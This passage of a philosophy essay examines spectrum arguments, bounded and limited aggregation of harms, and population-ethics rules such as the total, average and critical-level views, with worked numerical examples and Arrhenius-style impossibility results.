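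A second argument from Bentham's Bulldog is harder to answer because it varies how long the pain lasts to get around a supposed break in intensity. It starts with a ten-minute pain just above the break. Shortening the pain by one second and giving it to 100,000 times as many people seems to make things worse. Repeating this until each pain lasts only a second leaves 10^2,995 victims for every original one. Replacing each of those one-second pains with ten minutes of a pain just below the break seems to make things worse too. Anyone who says that no number of the milder pains can outweigh the original one has to deny that at least one of these changes made things worse.

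(A different family of views accepts that small harms add up among themselves but ignores them when something much worse is at stake.)

### Giving up transitivity

Temkin, whose preferences among fireplaces formed a cycle, and another philosopher, Stuart Rachels, accept every link but deny the conclusion. Temkin's version, which Norcross discusses, compares 25 very long lives, labelled A to Y. Life A contains two years of excruciating torture. Life B contains four years of slightly less intense pain, and each later life doubles the duration and slightly reduces the intensity. Each life seems worse than the one before. Life Y contains more than 32 million years of pain from a mild hangnail. Temkin judges that Y is better than A, and concludes that "better than" is not transitive.

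Norcross accepts the links and distrusts the judgement about A and Y. Two years out of 32 million is the same proportion as 2.6 minutes out of an eighty-year life, and nobody can imagine a hangnail that lasts for millions of years. (How badly people judge large numbers is a question for psychology.)

He also finds a problem in Temkin's explanation of the judgement. Temkin suggests that torture can score up to 10 for badness, depending on how long it lasts, while a hangnail can never score more than 1. Suppose A scores 7. If B is worse than A, it must score more than 7, and C must score more than B. The scores keep rising, so they can never fall to 1. If badness works as Temkin suggests, one of the links must be false, and there is no longer any reason to give up transitivity.

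Norcross uses the case of a runaway three-car trolley to show what giving up transitivity would mean for an agent. The driver can press one of three buttons, each of which sends all the cars down a different track. The left track leads to one death, the middle track to a million broken legs, and the right track to ten billion mild headaches. If he does nothing, one car goes down each track and all three harms happen. Suppose one death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death. Doing nothing is the worst option, but whichever button he presses, another would have been better. A driver who must always do what is best therefore has no permissible option.

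Dorsey also thinks a moral theory is defective if it implies that everything an agent can do is wrong. An agent with cyclic preferences can be exploited too. It would pay a penny each time to swap its option for one it prefers, and after three swaps it would have lost three pennies and be back with its original option.

Giving up transitivity may not even avoid a sharp break. Bentham's Bulldog cites an argument by the philosopher Theron Pummer that compares each harm on the spectrum directly with the worst one. Enough broken legs can outweigh a death, but on this view no number of headaches can. So somewhere between them there must be two almost identical harms, only one of which can outweigh a death if enough people suffer it.

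Giving up completeness doesn't help Norcross's critics much either, because they want to forbid killing the innocent person but allow leaving people with their headaches. Suppose the death and the headaches cannot be ranked. If an act is permissible only when it is at least as good as every alternative, both choices are wrong. If an act is permissible whenever no alternative is better, both are allowed.

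### A ceiling on small harms

Bounded aggregation keeps both transitivity and completeness. On this view, each extra case of a given pain adds to the total, but the additions shrink fast enough that the total never passes a ceiling. If the first dust speck counts as 1, the second as 0.5, the third as 0.25 and so on, the total stays below 2, however many people get specks.

The additions can also shrink more slowly. Let s be the badness of a pain when only one person has it, again with a mild headache at 1 and an hour of agony at 1,000. Suppose that when n people have the same pain, the total is:

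T(n, s) = 500 × s × n ÷ (n + 499)

One headache still scores 1, but 499 headaches score 250 and a million score 499.75. The total never reaches 500, however many headaches are added. An hour of agony scores 1,000, so no number of people with headaches can outweigh it.

Eleven people with a pain of 100 units score 1,078, which is worse than one person's agony. And 125 headaches score just over 100, so they outweigh one person's 100-unit pain. But 1,078 is above the ceiling for headaches, so no number of them can outweigh eleven people with that pain, and the chain fails at this step.

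This exposes a gap in Norcross's argument. He supports his links by comparing one person's greater harm with many people's lesser harm, but most links in the chain compare two groups of people. If harms add up, this makes no difference, because if 125 headaches outweigh one pain, then 1,375 headaches outweigh eleven such pains. On a bounded view, that multiplication is not valid. Carlson also rejects Norcross's general argument, which he says relies on a false assumption.

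Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, finds a mistake in several versions of the spectrum argument, including Temkin's and the one Dorsey set out to resist. These versions rest on the assumption that a series of harms, each a little milder than the last, must eventually reach the mildest harm. But an endless series can converge on a limit that is still worse than the mildest harm. Similarly, pains of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 units, and so on, keep getting worse but never reach 2.

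The formula shows how this can happen even if continuity is true. For any crowd in pain, there is a slightly milder pain that would be worse overall if enough people had it. But the total for a pain of s units can't exceed 500 × s, so only pains above 2 units can total more than the 1,000 units of agony. A series that starts with the agony and gets worse overall at every step can therefore continue forever, but it never reaches 2 units, so it never reaches a headache at 1. Its steps have to get smaller as the crowds grow. Once a million people have a given pain, a pain even 0.05% milder can't be worse overall, however many people have it.

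Broome first made this objection in *No Argument against the Continuity of Value* (2010), a reply to Dorsey. Schönherr accepts it but thinks it is easy to avoid by using a chain with a fixed number of steps, which must eventually reach its last step. His own chain starts with an early death, moves to serious migraines seven days a week, then six, then five, and ends with a single barely noticeable headache that lasts one minute.

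Broome discusses chains of this kind for populations, and thinks they seem convincing because people confuse two claims. One is that for any crowd, greater numbers can make up for some small reduction in severity, which may differ from crowd to crowd. The other is that greater numbers can make up for the same small reduction for every crowd. Only the second guarantees that the chain reaches the end, and Broome doubts that intuition can tell the two apart. This doesn't entirely answer Schönherr, since people can judge his links one by one without relying on either general claim. For example, it is hard to believe that a crowd with migraines six days a week could be worse than any number of people, however large, with migraines five days a week. Broome isn't defending Less either. Schönherr names him and Norcross as people who think enough headaches can outweigh a life.

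Ibrahim Dagher defended bounded aggregation in the 2026 exchange, although he gave the additive view about a 40% chance of being right and was most worried by arguments about risk. Bentham's Bulldog objected that if every kind of pain has a ceiling, torture has one too. In the formula, the ceiling for hours of agony is 500,000 units. If a million people are already in agony, one more person's hour adds about 0.00025 units, while the world's first headache adds 1. An optimiser using this measure would put the extra person through agony to prevent that headache. A defender could put ceilings only on minor pains, but would then have to say where on the spectrum the ceilings stop, which brings back the problem of finding a break in the spectrum.

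The million people in agony could be in a distant galaxy, unaffected by the choice. Bounded aggregation therefore violates separability, the principle that the ranking of two outcomes does not depend on people the choice doesn't affect. Bentham's Bulldog finds it very hard to believe that the badness of a headache here depends on how many aliens have headaches.

Bentham's Bulldog also objected that the view protects the torture victim only by making later dust specks count for less than the first. One reader answered that every speck can be equally bad if the scale of overall value is not proportional to the amount of suffering. That answers this objection, but if a million people were already in agony, the optimiser would still choose one more hour of agony over the first headache.

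## Can trivial harms be left out of the sum without contradiction?

Many people who would save one life rather than cure any number of headaches still think that enough serious injuries could outweigh a life. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. About 64% answered that preventing enough cases of paraplegia should come before saving a young adult's life, but that curing headaches never should. Only 4% answered, as full aggregation implies, that enough cases of either should come before saving the life.

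Limited aggregation is an attempt to turn the majority's answer into a rule. On this view, lesser harms can be added up against a greater one only if each is serious enough in comparison with it. Bounded aggregation protects a dying person by making each additional headache count for less. Limited aggregation instead gives a billion headaches a billion times the weight of one when the alternative is a sprained ankle, and no weight when the alternative is a death.

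### Which harms count

Frances Kamm defended a version of this view in 1993. Her Principle of Irrelevant Utilities holds that some gains and losses are too small to affect a decision when other people have much more at stake. If a rescuer can either save one dying person or save another and also cure a third person's sore throat, the sore throat should not determine who is saved. Scanlon, who wanted Jones freed from the transmitter room however many people were watching, had a similar rule that the numbers on each side matter only if the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. Otherwise we should prevent the greater harm, no matter how many people would suffer the lesser one.

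Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, gave the idea a more exact form, which he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. It has five clauses:

1. Everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if the agent cannot satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the help would improve the person's wellbeing, and the worse off the person would be without it.
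4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim.
5. The agent should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

These rules are known as the Relevance View. They must all define "strong enough", and Voorhoeve bases his definition on what people may do for themselves. Suppose P is about to become paraplegic, a stranger is dying, and P can treat only himself or the stranger. Saving the stranger would be admirable, but P may put himself first. If P were only about to get a headache, he would have to save the stranger. A claim is relevant if the person who has it may put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. An outsider can sympathise with P's wish to escape paraplegia even when a life is at stake, but not with a wish to escape a headache.

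The philosopher John Halstead objected that anyone can keep adjusting a principle until it gives the desired verdicts. Voorhoeve replies that a principle gains support from explaining confident judgements. His test also has some independent support, because people already believe that morality lets them favour themselves up to a point. Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, adds that people who would have been wrong to cure their own headache instead of saving a life can hardly complain when a stranger also puts the life first. This argument works if each person's complaint is considered separately. A full aggregationist would say that a billion people with headaches together have a stronger complaint than any one of them.

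### Mixed groups

In *On Limited Aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) asked how the rule applies when people in the same group have claims of different strengths, as they would in a real hospital. In his cases, ten severe impairments outweigh one death, and ten mild impairments outweigh one severe one. A mild impairment is relevant to a severe one but not to a death. Suppose, for illustration, that a death has a strength of 99, a severe impairment 10 and a mild one 1.5, and that a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim.

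A rescuer can save either one dying person or ten people facing severe impairment. The ten have the larger total, 100 to 99. Then ten people facing mild impairment join each side. Since this adds the same amount to both totals, one would expect the side with the ten severe impairments to still have the larger one.

Whether the mildly impaired people count depends on what "the strongest competing claim" means. A claim competes only with claims on the other side, because the rescuer can satisfy everyone on the same side together. The mildly impaired people on the dying person's side therefore count, because the strongest competing claim is a severe impairment, while those on the other side do not, because the strongest competing claim is a death. The dying person's side now wins by 114 (99 + 15) to 100.

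Tomlin calls this reading "anchor by competition". The verdict flips only because the original contest was close. If death had a strength of 80, the ten would still have won by 100 to 95, but the rule would count some people's claims and ignore identical claims from others. Tomlin's more extreme case adds one mildly impaired person to the dying person's side and a billion to the other. With the original figures, the dying person's side wins by 100.5 to 100, because none of the billion count.

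The other reading, anchor by strength, compares every claim with the strongest claim on either side, so equal claims get equal treatment. In both of these cases the rescuer ignores all the newcomers and saves the people with severe impairments. But suppose a lifeboat crew can reach either a hundred people facing mild impairment or ten facing severe impairment. The hundred win by 150 to 100, and the crew set off towards them. Then they learn that somebody in that group is dying. The hundred mild claims are no longer relevant, and the score becomes 99 to 100. On this reading, the crew should now turn around because somebody in the group they were going to save is dying.

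An editor suggested to Tomlin that if any mild impairment competes with a death, all mild impairments should drop out. This gives sensible verdicts in the billion-person and lifeboat cases, but it only covers claims of equal strength. If the one person who joins the dying person's side has an impairment very slightly milder than the billion's, that claim still counts, and the billion lose again.

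In *The Relevance View*, Mann (2020) replied to Tomlin that the view's internal logic is sound, and defended anchor by competition. Her *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices* (2022) suggests why equal claims might count unequally. She argues that a claim is a reason to choose an option over a particular alternative, not a reason for that option in general. Relieving a mild impairment can then be a reason to help one group rather than people with severe impairments, but no reason to help another group rather than somebody who is dying. This makes the unequal treatment less arbitrary. It is still hard to accept that a group should lose after gaining a billion claims while its rival gains only one.

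### Three islands

A simpler difficulty arises when there are three groups. *A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (Kowalczyk, 2024) describes a ship's captain who has a supply of medicine. Without it, the only inhabitant of island A will die, 1,000 people on island B will each lose an arm, and 1,000,000 people on island C will each lose a finger. Losing an arm is close enough to death to be relevant to it, and losing a finger is close enough to losing an arm, but not to death. The thousand arms outweigh the death, and the million fingers outweigh the thousand arms.

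If the ship can reach only A and B, the captain should go to B. If it can reach only B and C, he should go to C. If it can reach only A and C, he should go to A, because the fingers are irrelevant when weighed against a death. This is a short version of Norcross's chain from a death to a headache. Under limited aggregation, every step in that chain holds but the conclusion is false.

Whichever two islands are in reach, the people on the third suffer anyway, so there are only three possible outcomes. Let S(A) be the suffering score of the outcome in which the captain saves island A, and likewise for B and C, with lower scores better. To match the three verdicts, a suffering metric would need:

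S(A) < S(C) < S(B) < S(A)

No numbers satisfy this, however cleverly one weights arms and fingers.

Kamm, Scanlon and Voorhoeve can answer that their rules are about whom to save, not which outcome is better. Temkin, who applies the idea to outcomes, gives up the transitivity of "better than". Tomlin thinks a cycle in "ought to be chosen over" is much less troubling than one in "better than". In his utilitarian example, an agent can award a prize to one of three candidates, here called Ann, Bob and Cat. Bystanders would be happiest if Ann won, then Bob, then Cat, but Cat would be miserable to lose to Ann in particular. A utilitarian may have to choose Ann over Bob, Bob over Cat, and Cat over Ann. But Cat's misery is part of the outcome, and a suffering metric would include it. The captain's three choices have no such difference between them, since the same three outcomes come up each time.

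When all three islands are in reach, Voorhoeve's rule compares every claim with the strongest one on any other island. Because of the death on A, the fingers no longer count, and the captain should go to B. Bringing A within reach therefore makes him switch from C to B, even though he does not go to A. Voorhoeve defends this by arguing that sparing a multitude a minor harm instead of saving the dying person would disrespect that person, whereas sparing many people a serious harm would not.

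Mann supports the Relevance View but thinks Voorhoeve's extension of it to three options fails. In one of her cases, an agent can save one person from death, or 1,000 people from serious injury, or 999 people from serious injury and a million from headaches. The injuries easily outweigh the death, so the choice is between the last two options. These differ by one injury and a million headaches, and on her assumptions the headaches matter more. But Voorhoeve's rule discards the headaches because a death is also at stake, so it picks the 1,000 injuries. Mann thinks respect for the dying person only requires the agent not to count headaches against that person's life.

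A further case shows how an option that nobody would choose can distort the result. An agent can keep one person in full health while a million others get headaches, or let that person die and spare the million. The Relevance View tells the agent to save the life. Now add the option of letting everyone die. If each person's claim is measured from the worst that could happen to them, the million now have claims to their lives, which are clearly relevant. With full health at 100, a headache at 99 and death at 0, the scores are:

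- saving the one person: 100 + 99 × 1,000,000 = 99,000,100
- preventing the headaches: 100 × 1,000,000 = 100,000,000

The agent should therefore let the person die to prevent headaches. Voorhoeve explicitly excluded cases in which someone could end up at more than two levels of wellbeing. An optimiser would have to deal with them, because it considers every available option and most choices include some disastrous options.

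Splitting claims into smaller steps does not help. If an agent could restore a dying person to any of a hundred levels of health, then under the rule, a full cure would count as satisfying a hundred claims of 1 unit each. None of those claims is strong enough to make a headache irrelevant, so a million headaches would outweigh the cure.

Mann's solution is to compare options only in pairs, which makes clear what each person stands to gain. She then needs a way to choose when the pairs form a cycle. The philosopher Campbell Brown would permit every option in a cycle, including the headaches, which Mann finds as wrong as preferring the headaches to a life. She compares the problem to a boxing tournament in which each of three boxers has beaten one opponent and lost to the other. If one lost by a knockout and the others on points, the knockout counts as the worst defeat.

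For a cycle of three, Mann's rule compares each option with the one that beats it, and picks the option with the most to be said for it in that comparison. On Kowalczyk's islands, the captain can cite one life in favour of A against B, a thousand arms in favour of B against C, and nothing in favour of C against A. The thousand arms outweigh the life, so he should go to B. This verdict is plausible, and the rule gives an agent something definite to do. But Mann accepts that when there are more than two options, reasons of this kind cannot be represented as adding value to an option. An optimiser could follow her rule, but it would have no fixed score for each outcome to minimise.

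### Horton's dilemma

Some versions of limited aggregation respond to Tomlin's cases by balancing claims against each other instead of adding them all up. Steuwer's version matches opposing claims, starting with the strongest, and decides by the claims left unmatched. It also lets people with strong claims veto the counting of claims that are irrelevant to theirs, if counting those claims would prevent their own rescue.

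Joe Horton argued in *Always Aggregate* (2018) that every form of limited aggregation faces a dilemma. Hart (2025), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, illustrates the dilemma with two hospital wards. A director has enough resources for only one of them. Ward A has a dying man, and Ward B has a thousand people who will each lose a finger. Losing a finger is irrelevant when weighed against a death, so the director chooses Ward A. Then more patients arrive who will each lose a limb, a hundred in Ward A and five in Ward B.

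Limbs are relevant to a death, and Hart stipulates that four limbs match one death and two fingers match one limb. If the director first compares the five limbs in Ward B with the death, the limbs outweigh it. The death then no longer prevents the fingers from counting, and the thousand fingers outweigh the hundred limbs in Ward A. The director switches to Ward B, although Ward A has gained twenty times as many limb patients as Ward B. Hart agrees with Horton that this would be devastating, and thinks Steuwer's view allows a version of it.

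Avoiding this result has a price. Suppose there are four wards:

| Ward | Patients |
|---|---|
| A | 1 person who will die |
| B | 5 people who will each lose a limb |
| C | 100 people who will become paraplegic |
| D | 1,000 people who will each lose a finger |

In separate choices, B beats A and D beats C. If the hospital merges A with C in one ward and B with D in another, one would expect B and D to win. But a view that avoids the earlier absurdity has to favour A and C. Otherwise it would favour A over D, then switch to D's ward after a hundred paraplegic patients joined A and only five people losing limbs joined D.

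Hart shows that no form of limited aggregation can avoid this second problem. If the same wards are instead paired A against D and C against B, then A and C win, because fingers are irrelevant to a death and a hundred cases of paraplegia outweigh five lost limbs. So if merging two winners always produced a winner, A and C together would have to both beat and lose to B and D together. Hart concludes that limited aggregationists should give up that merging principle, but that they can and should avoid the first problem.

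Hart proposes matching each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side. When a hundred people about to lose limbs arrive in Ward A and five in Ward B, the five are matched with five of the hundred. No claim is matched with the death, the fingers remain irrelevant, and Ward A takes priority. In the merged wards, the limbs are matched with cases of paraplegia, so again nothing outweighs the death. Hart thinks this is also more respectful, because a patient who misses out can be told that someone with a similar need came first.

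He compares the merged wards to a football team whose players are each worse than their opponents in the same position but play better together. The comparison shows that options that win individually can lose when combined. But people can observe team play, whereas the only supposed interaction between the patients comes from limited aggregation itself.

In Horton's example, an agent faces two pairs of buttons and must choose A or B from one and C or D from the other. If the agent's arms are too short to reach both pairs at once, the agent should press B and then D. With slightly longer arms, the agent may press A and C together. Hart replies that the relevant question is whether one choice restricts the other, not how long the agent's arms are. An agent who is free to choose from each pair faces two decisions and should press B and D. If the wiring only allows A with C or B with D, the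 agent faces one decision and should press A and C.

This removes the dependence on arm length, but the outcome still depends on options the agent does not take. With free choice there are four combinations, and the agent picks B and D. The wiring removes only the combinations A with D and B with C, yet the agent then picks A and C. An optimiser with a fixed score for each outcome would never change its choice because a rejected option disappeared. Mann thinks her response to Tomlin could also be adapted to Horton's dilemma, but anchor by competition, which she defends, already lets a group lose its lead when it gains a billion claims and its rival gains only one.

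### One choice after another

In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020), Horton gave another argument against limited aggregation, based on small risks of death. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that the same conflict arises without any risk. Suppose that twenty arms outweigh a life, twenty fingers outweigh an arm, and no number of fingers outweighs a life. An agent knows in advance that three choices are coming, each affecting different people:

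| Day | Choice | Limited aggregation saves |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives or 40 arms | 40 arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms or 1,600 fingers | 1,600 fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers or 1 life | 1 life |

By Wednesday the agent has saved 1 life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. Making the opposite choice each day would have saved 2 lives, 80 arms and 3,200 fingers, twice as many of each. Under any plausible form of limited aggregation, an agent choosing once between those two totals should choose the larger.

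Wu thinks limited aggregationists have to decide which of two perspectives governs a case like this. On the immediate perspective, only the people affected by today's choice give the agent reasons today, so the agent should decide each day's choice separately and accept the smaller total. On the planning perspective, the agent should choose the best available sequence and stick to it. That means saving the two lives on Monday, even though saving the forty arms would be right if Monday's choice were the only one.

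Horton objects to both the immediate and the planning perspective. An agent who takes the immediate perspective would accept the larger total if offered it all at once on Monday, but would refuse to reach it in three steps. If an agent who takes the planning perspective has a weak heart and may not live until Tuesday, she has to know how many choices remain before deciding whom to save today. Wu replies that each objection assumes the other perspective, so neither objection should worry someone who has chosen one of the two perspectives.

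He also points out that other common beliefs lead to similar conflicts. Most people think nobody has to give up a minute fraction of a cent so that a stranger can gain a dollar. But if the choice came up often enough, someone who refused every time would save one dollar and deprive an enormous number of strangers of a dollar each. So the conflict alone does not refute limited aggregation, but it does limit how an optimiser could use the rule. An optimiser that applies it one choice at a time can end up producing half of what was available, and one that plans ahead has to know which choices are still to come.

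Full aggregation avoids the problem, because the best choice each day also gives the best total. A full aggregationist who accepted Monday's and Tuesday's verdicts would save the 3,200 fingers on Wednesday. These choices would save 40 arms and 4,800 fingers over the three days, and all three people whose lives were at stake would die.

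## Can any rule for ranking populations avoid repellent conclusions?

The hospital director, the ship's captain and Norcross's trolley driver all decide what happens to people who exist either way. Many other choices change who exists. A couple makes such a choice when deciding whether to have a child, and a government that subsidises childcare affects thousands of these decisions. Weighing each person's gains against other people's losses doesn't settle these choices, because someone who never exists has no level of wellbeing from which to measure a gain or loss.

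When the number of people is fixed, adding up their scores ranks outcomes the same way as averaging them. For five people, the total is always five times the average. When populations differ in size, the two methods can disagree, and the position of zero also matters. Philosophers who compare populations therefore start from welfare levels, which are numbers for how well or badly each person's life goes, with zero marking the point below which a life is not worth living. In the examples here, an excellent life is at +90, a life of agony at −90, and a drab life only just worth living at +0.1.

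### The total rule

Under the total rule, the population with the larger sum of welfare is better. Ten billion people at +90 have a total of 900 billion, while ten trillion people at +0.1 have a total of 1 trillion, so the second population is better. Parfit described this result in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and named it the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, though its members have lives barely worth living.

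The total rule can lead to a repellent conclusion even with small populations. Sakamoto (2025), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, compares ten people at level 10 with 101 people at level 1, where level 1 means barely surviving in poverty. The totals are 100 and 101, so the rule ranks the larger population higher.

The total rule also implies what Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which the larger population includes people in torment. Ten billion people at −90 total −900 billion. Adding 20 trillion people at +0.1 brings the total to 1.1 trillion, which again exceeds the excellent lives' total of 900 billion. Arrhenius points out that someone who gives suffering more weight than happiness could accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still reject this one, but enough drab lives can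 offset the suffering at any finite weight. If suffering counts ten times as much, the number of drab lives needed only rises from just over 18 trillion to just over 99 trillion.

The total rule also ranks ten billion lives of agony (a total of −900 billion) above ten trillion lives that are almost worth living (−0.1 each, a total of −1 trillion). This is the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, which is Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion with the signs reversed. According to *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen, 2022), the philosopher Tim Mulgan considers it at least as repugnant as the original.

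A suffering metric avoids the original conclusion, because no population can score better than one whose members have excellent lives and never suffer. But it implies a harsher form of the reverse conclusion, because it counts only the suffering in a life. Suppose a life of agony contains a million units of suffering and a mild headache is 1 unit. Ten billion lives of agony then contain 10 quadrillion units, so an optimiser would choose them over 20 quadrillion blissful lives with one headache each.

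### The average rule

The average rule ranks populations by welfare per person, so it ranks ten trillion people at +0.1 far below ten billion at +90.

The average rule runs into trouble when people are added to an existing population. Take 1,000 people at +90. Adding one tortured person at −100 lowers the average to 89.8, while adding 100 people at +10 lowers it to 82.7. The rule therefore ranks adding the tortured person above adding a hundred people whose lives are worth living. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, named this the Sadistic Conclusion. It follows even when the added lives are almost as good as the existing ones, since adding 235 people at +89 lowers the average slightly more than adding the one person at −100 does.

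Averaging suffering instead of welfare still leads to repellent conclusions. If 1,000 people each suffer 90 units, creating another 1,000 who each suffer 80 units reduces the average from 90 to 85. An optimiser minimising average suffering would create them, even though this adds 80,000 units of suffering and relieves nobody.

The average rule also makes a decision depend on people it doesn't affect. Suppose a couple's child would live at +50. If everyone who has ever lived averages 49, having the child raises the average. But if historians discover that the ancient Egyptians were happier than anyone had thought, so that the true average is 51, having the child lowers it. Parfit objected that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children". One could leave the dead out of the average, but the welfare of people on distant planets would still matter to the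 couple's decision.

The principle of separability, which bounded aggregation also violates, rules this out. In Mogensen's version, population X is at least as good as population Y if and only if X together with any third population Z is at least as good as Y together with Z. The total rule satisfies separability because Z adds the same amount to both totals. Mogensen finds separability extremely compelling, though less so than transitivity.

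This dependence on other people also keeps the average rule from fully escaping the Repugnant Conclusion. Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, show that many rules thought to avoid it do so only because the usual formal definitions leave out some repugnant cases. Suppose 100 billion people have already lived at a welfare level of −10. Adding ten billion people at +90 brings the average to about −0.9, while adding ten trillion at +0.1 brings it to exactly 0, so the average rule favours adding the ten trillion barely good lives.

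### The critical-level rule

A critical level is the welfare level at which an extra person makes the outcome neither better nor worse. The total rule sets it at zero. The critical-level rule sets it higher, say at 5, and adds up how far each life is above or below that level. This rule satisfies separability and ranks the drab population very low. Ten billion people at +90 score 10 billion × 85 = 850 billion, while ten trillion people at +0.1 score 10 trillion × −4.9 = −49 trillion.

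Any life between 0 and 5 now counts as a loss even though it is worth living, and this leads to another version of the Sadistic Conclusion. Adding one person at −100 lowers the score by 105, while adding 100 people at +1 lowers it by 400, so the rule ranks adding the tortured person as better. Even 27 people at +1 would be enough for that result, since they lower the score by 108. The rule also ranks ten billion people at −90, who score −950 billion, far above ten trillion people whose lives are all worth living but who score −49 trillion.

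A milder Repugnant Conclusion also remains, because ten trillion people at +5.1 score 1 trillion, more than the 850 billion. Raising the critical level makes this result easier to accept, because the lives in the larger population must then be better, but it also widens the range of good lives that the rule counts as losses.

### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Arrhenius proved a series of theorems showing that no ranking of populations can satisfy certain sets of plausible conditions. The simplest for present purposes, which Eckersley describes as a more compelling version of an earlier paradox of Parfit's, uses four:

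- Quality: at least one population in which everyone has the same very high welfare is at least as good as any population, of any size, with very low positive welfare.
- Inequality aversion: take any three welfare levels and any group at the highest. If enough other people are at the lowest level, it is at least as good for everyone to be at the middle level instead.
- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
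- Dominance addition: making everyone who already exists better off, and adding people whose lives are worth living, does not make things worse.

The quality condition rules out the Repugnant Conclusion. The proof shows that anyone who accepts the other three conditions must reject quality. It follows Thomas's proof in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, with numbers filled in. Suppose the population that satisfies quality is ten billion people at +90, and that lives at +1, +2 and +3 are all barely worth living.

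1. Raise the ten billion to +91 and add a large number of people, C, at +1. By dominance addition, the result is no worse than the original population.
2. Move everyone to +2. The ten billion lose 89 each and the newcomers gain 1 each. By inequality aversion, this is at least as good as the result of step 1 if C is large enough, so choose such a C at the start.
3. Raise everyone from +2 to +3. By egalitarian dominance, this is better than the result of step 2.

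So the final population, in which everyone is at +3, is better than the mixed population in step 1. Quality implies that the original population is at least as good as the final one. If "better than" is transitive, the original is therefore better than the mixed population, which contradicts dominance addition. The same steps work for any other population that might satisfy quality.

Under the total rule, step 2 holds once C reaches 890 billion people. Another ranking might require far more people, but the proof works with any finite number.

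Arrhenius regards a different theorem as his strongest, because it replaces the most disputable conditions with weaker ones. It replaces the quality condition with one that rules out only a form of the Very Repugnant Conclusion. It replaces dominance addition with the requirement that there be some number of terrible lives whose addition would be no better than adding any number of lives worth living. The critical-level rule violates even this last requirement, because adding any number of terrible lives produces a finite loss, and adding enough people at +1 produces a larger one.

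Thomas found a mistake in the proof and repaired it, though the repaired proof gives a slightly weaker result. In the corrected version, some unaffected people exist whichever population the agent adds, and who they are may depend on how many of the added people suffer and how badly. Thomas doesn't think this makes the conclusion much less repugnant.

### Rejecting dominance addition

Step 1 makes the world worse under both the average and critical-level rules. If C is 890 billion, the average falls from 90 to 2, and the critical-level score falls from 850 billion to minus 2.7 trillion. Yet everyone who already existed is better off, and all the newcomers have lives worth living. Someone who rejects the step must hold that the existence of so many drab lives makes the world worse by more than the improvement in the other lives makes it better.

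Variable-value rules are designed to combine the total and average rules by making each extra person count for less as the population grows. For example, a rule might multiply the average welfare of n people by n ÷ (n + 10 billion). Ten billion people at +90 score 45, and no number of people at +0.1 can score more than 0.1. This rule also avoids the reverse conclusion, because ten billion people at −90 score −45, while any number of people at −0.1 score above −0.1.

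This formula also shows how Broome's objection to spectrum arguments applies to Parfit's spectrum argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit assumed that for any population, some larger one with slightly worse lives is better. The formula satisfies this assumption, but a series that starts with a score of 45 and improves at every step can never reach a welfare level below 45. Broome shows more generally that a complete ranking can avoid both the Repugnant Conclusion and its reverse. But his ranking covers only populations in which everyone is equally well off, so it excludes the mixed population in step 1. The formula gives that population a score of just under 2, which violates dominance addition.

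Parfit (2016) had a different objection to making extra people count for less. He argued that people whose lives are full of suffering matter no less when many others suffer too. In the formula, the first ten billion people at −90 take the score from 0 to −45, but going from one trillion such people to two trillion lowers it by less than half a unit. Parfit also thought it implausible to apply diminishing value to good lives only. Bounded aggregation faces the same objection.

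These rules may also be closer to the total rule than they look. Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, examined two leading versions. They required the rules to allow adding good lives in a very weak kind of case, and made plausible assumptions about how many people ever live and how well. Under those assumptions, the rules that met the requirement were nearly the same as the total rule, and had implications that should seem repugnant to anyone who rejects the total rule only because of the Repugnant Conclusion. In the formula above, this would mean replacing the 10 billion in the denominator with a number so large that the score grows almost in proportion to the total.

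Sakamoto constructs a rule that avoids both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusions by adding two scores. The first increases with total welfare but never passes a ceiling. The second is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare (for n people, the nth root of the product of their welfare levels), which drops to zero if anyone's welfare is at or below zero.

Suppose the ceiling is 1. Ten people at +100 then score about 101. If one person at zero joins them, the geometric mean becomes 0 and the score falls to about 1, which is lower than the score of one person alone at +1. Raising the other ten to a million each would not change this. Sakamoto proves that, given a few modest conditions, any rule that avoids both conclusions must sometimes treat adding a person at zero as a loss that no improvement in the other lives can make up for.

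### Rejecting inequality aversion or egalitarian dominance

Someone might instead object to step 2 because no number of gains from +1 to +2 can make up for the loss of ten billion excellent lives. The spectrum argument also counts against this objection, with welfare levels in place of harms. Thomas explains that a finite number of small steps, each worth perhaps a gram of chocolate, lead from an excellent life to a drab one. Anyone who rejects step 2 must therefore think that one person's loss of a gram of chocolate can matter more than gains at least as large to any number of worse-off people.

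Step 3 fails under a suffering metric. If nobody in the four populations suffers, all of them score zero, so raising everyone from +2 to +3 doesn't change the score. The metric satisfies the other three conditions when all lives are painless, because each condition requires only that one population be at least as good as, or no worse than, another. Once lives can contain suffering, the metric also violates dominance addition. If the existing people gain only happiness, and the newcomers have wonderful lives with one headache each, the metric ranks the result as worse. It also ranks ten billion painless lives at +90 no higher than the same number of painless lives at +1, which many people would find harder to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion.

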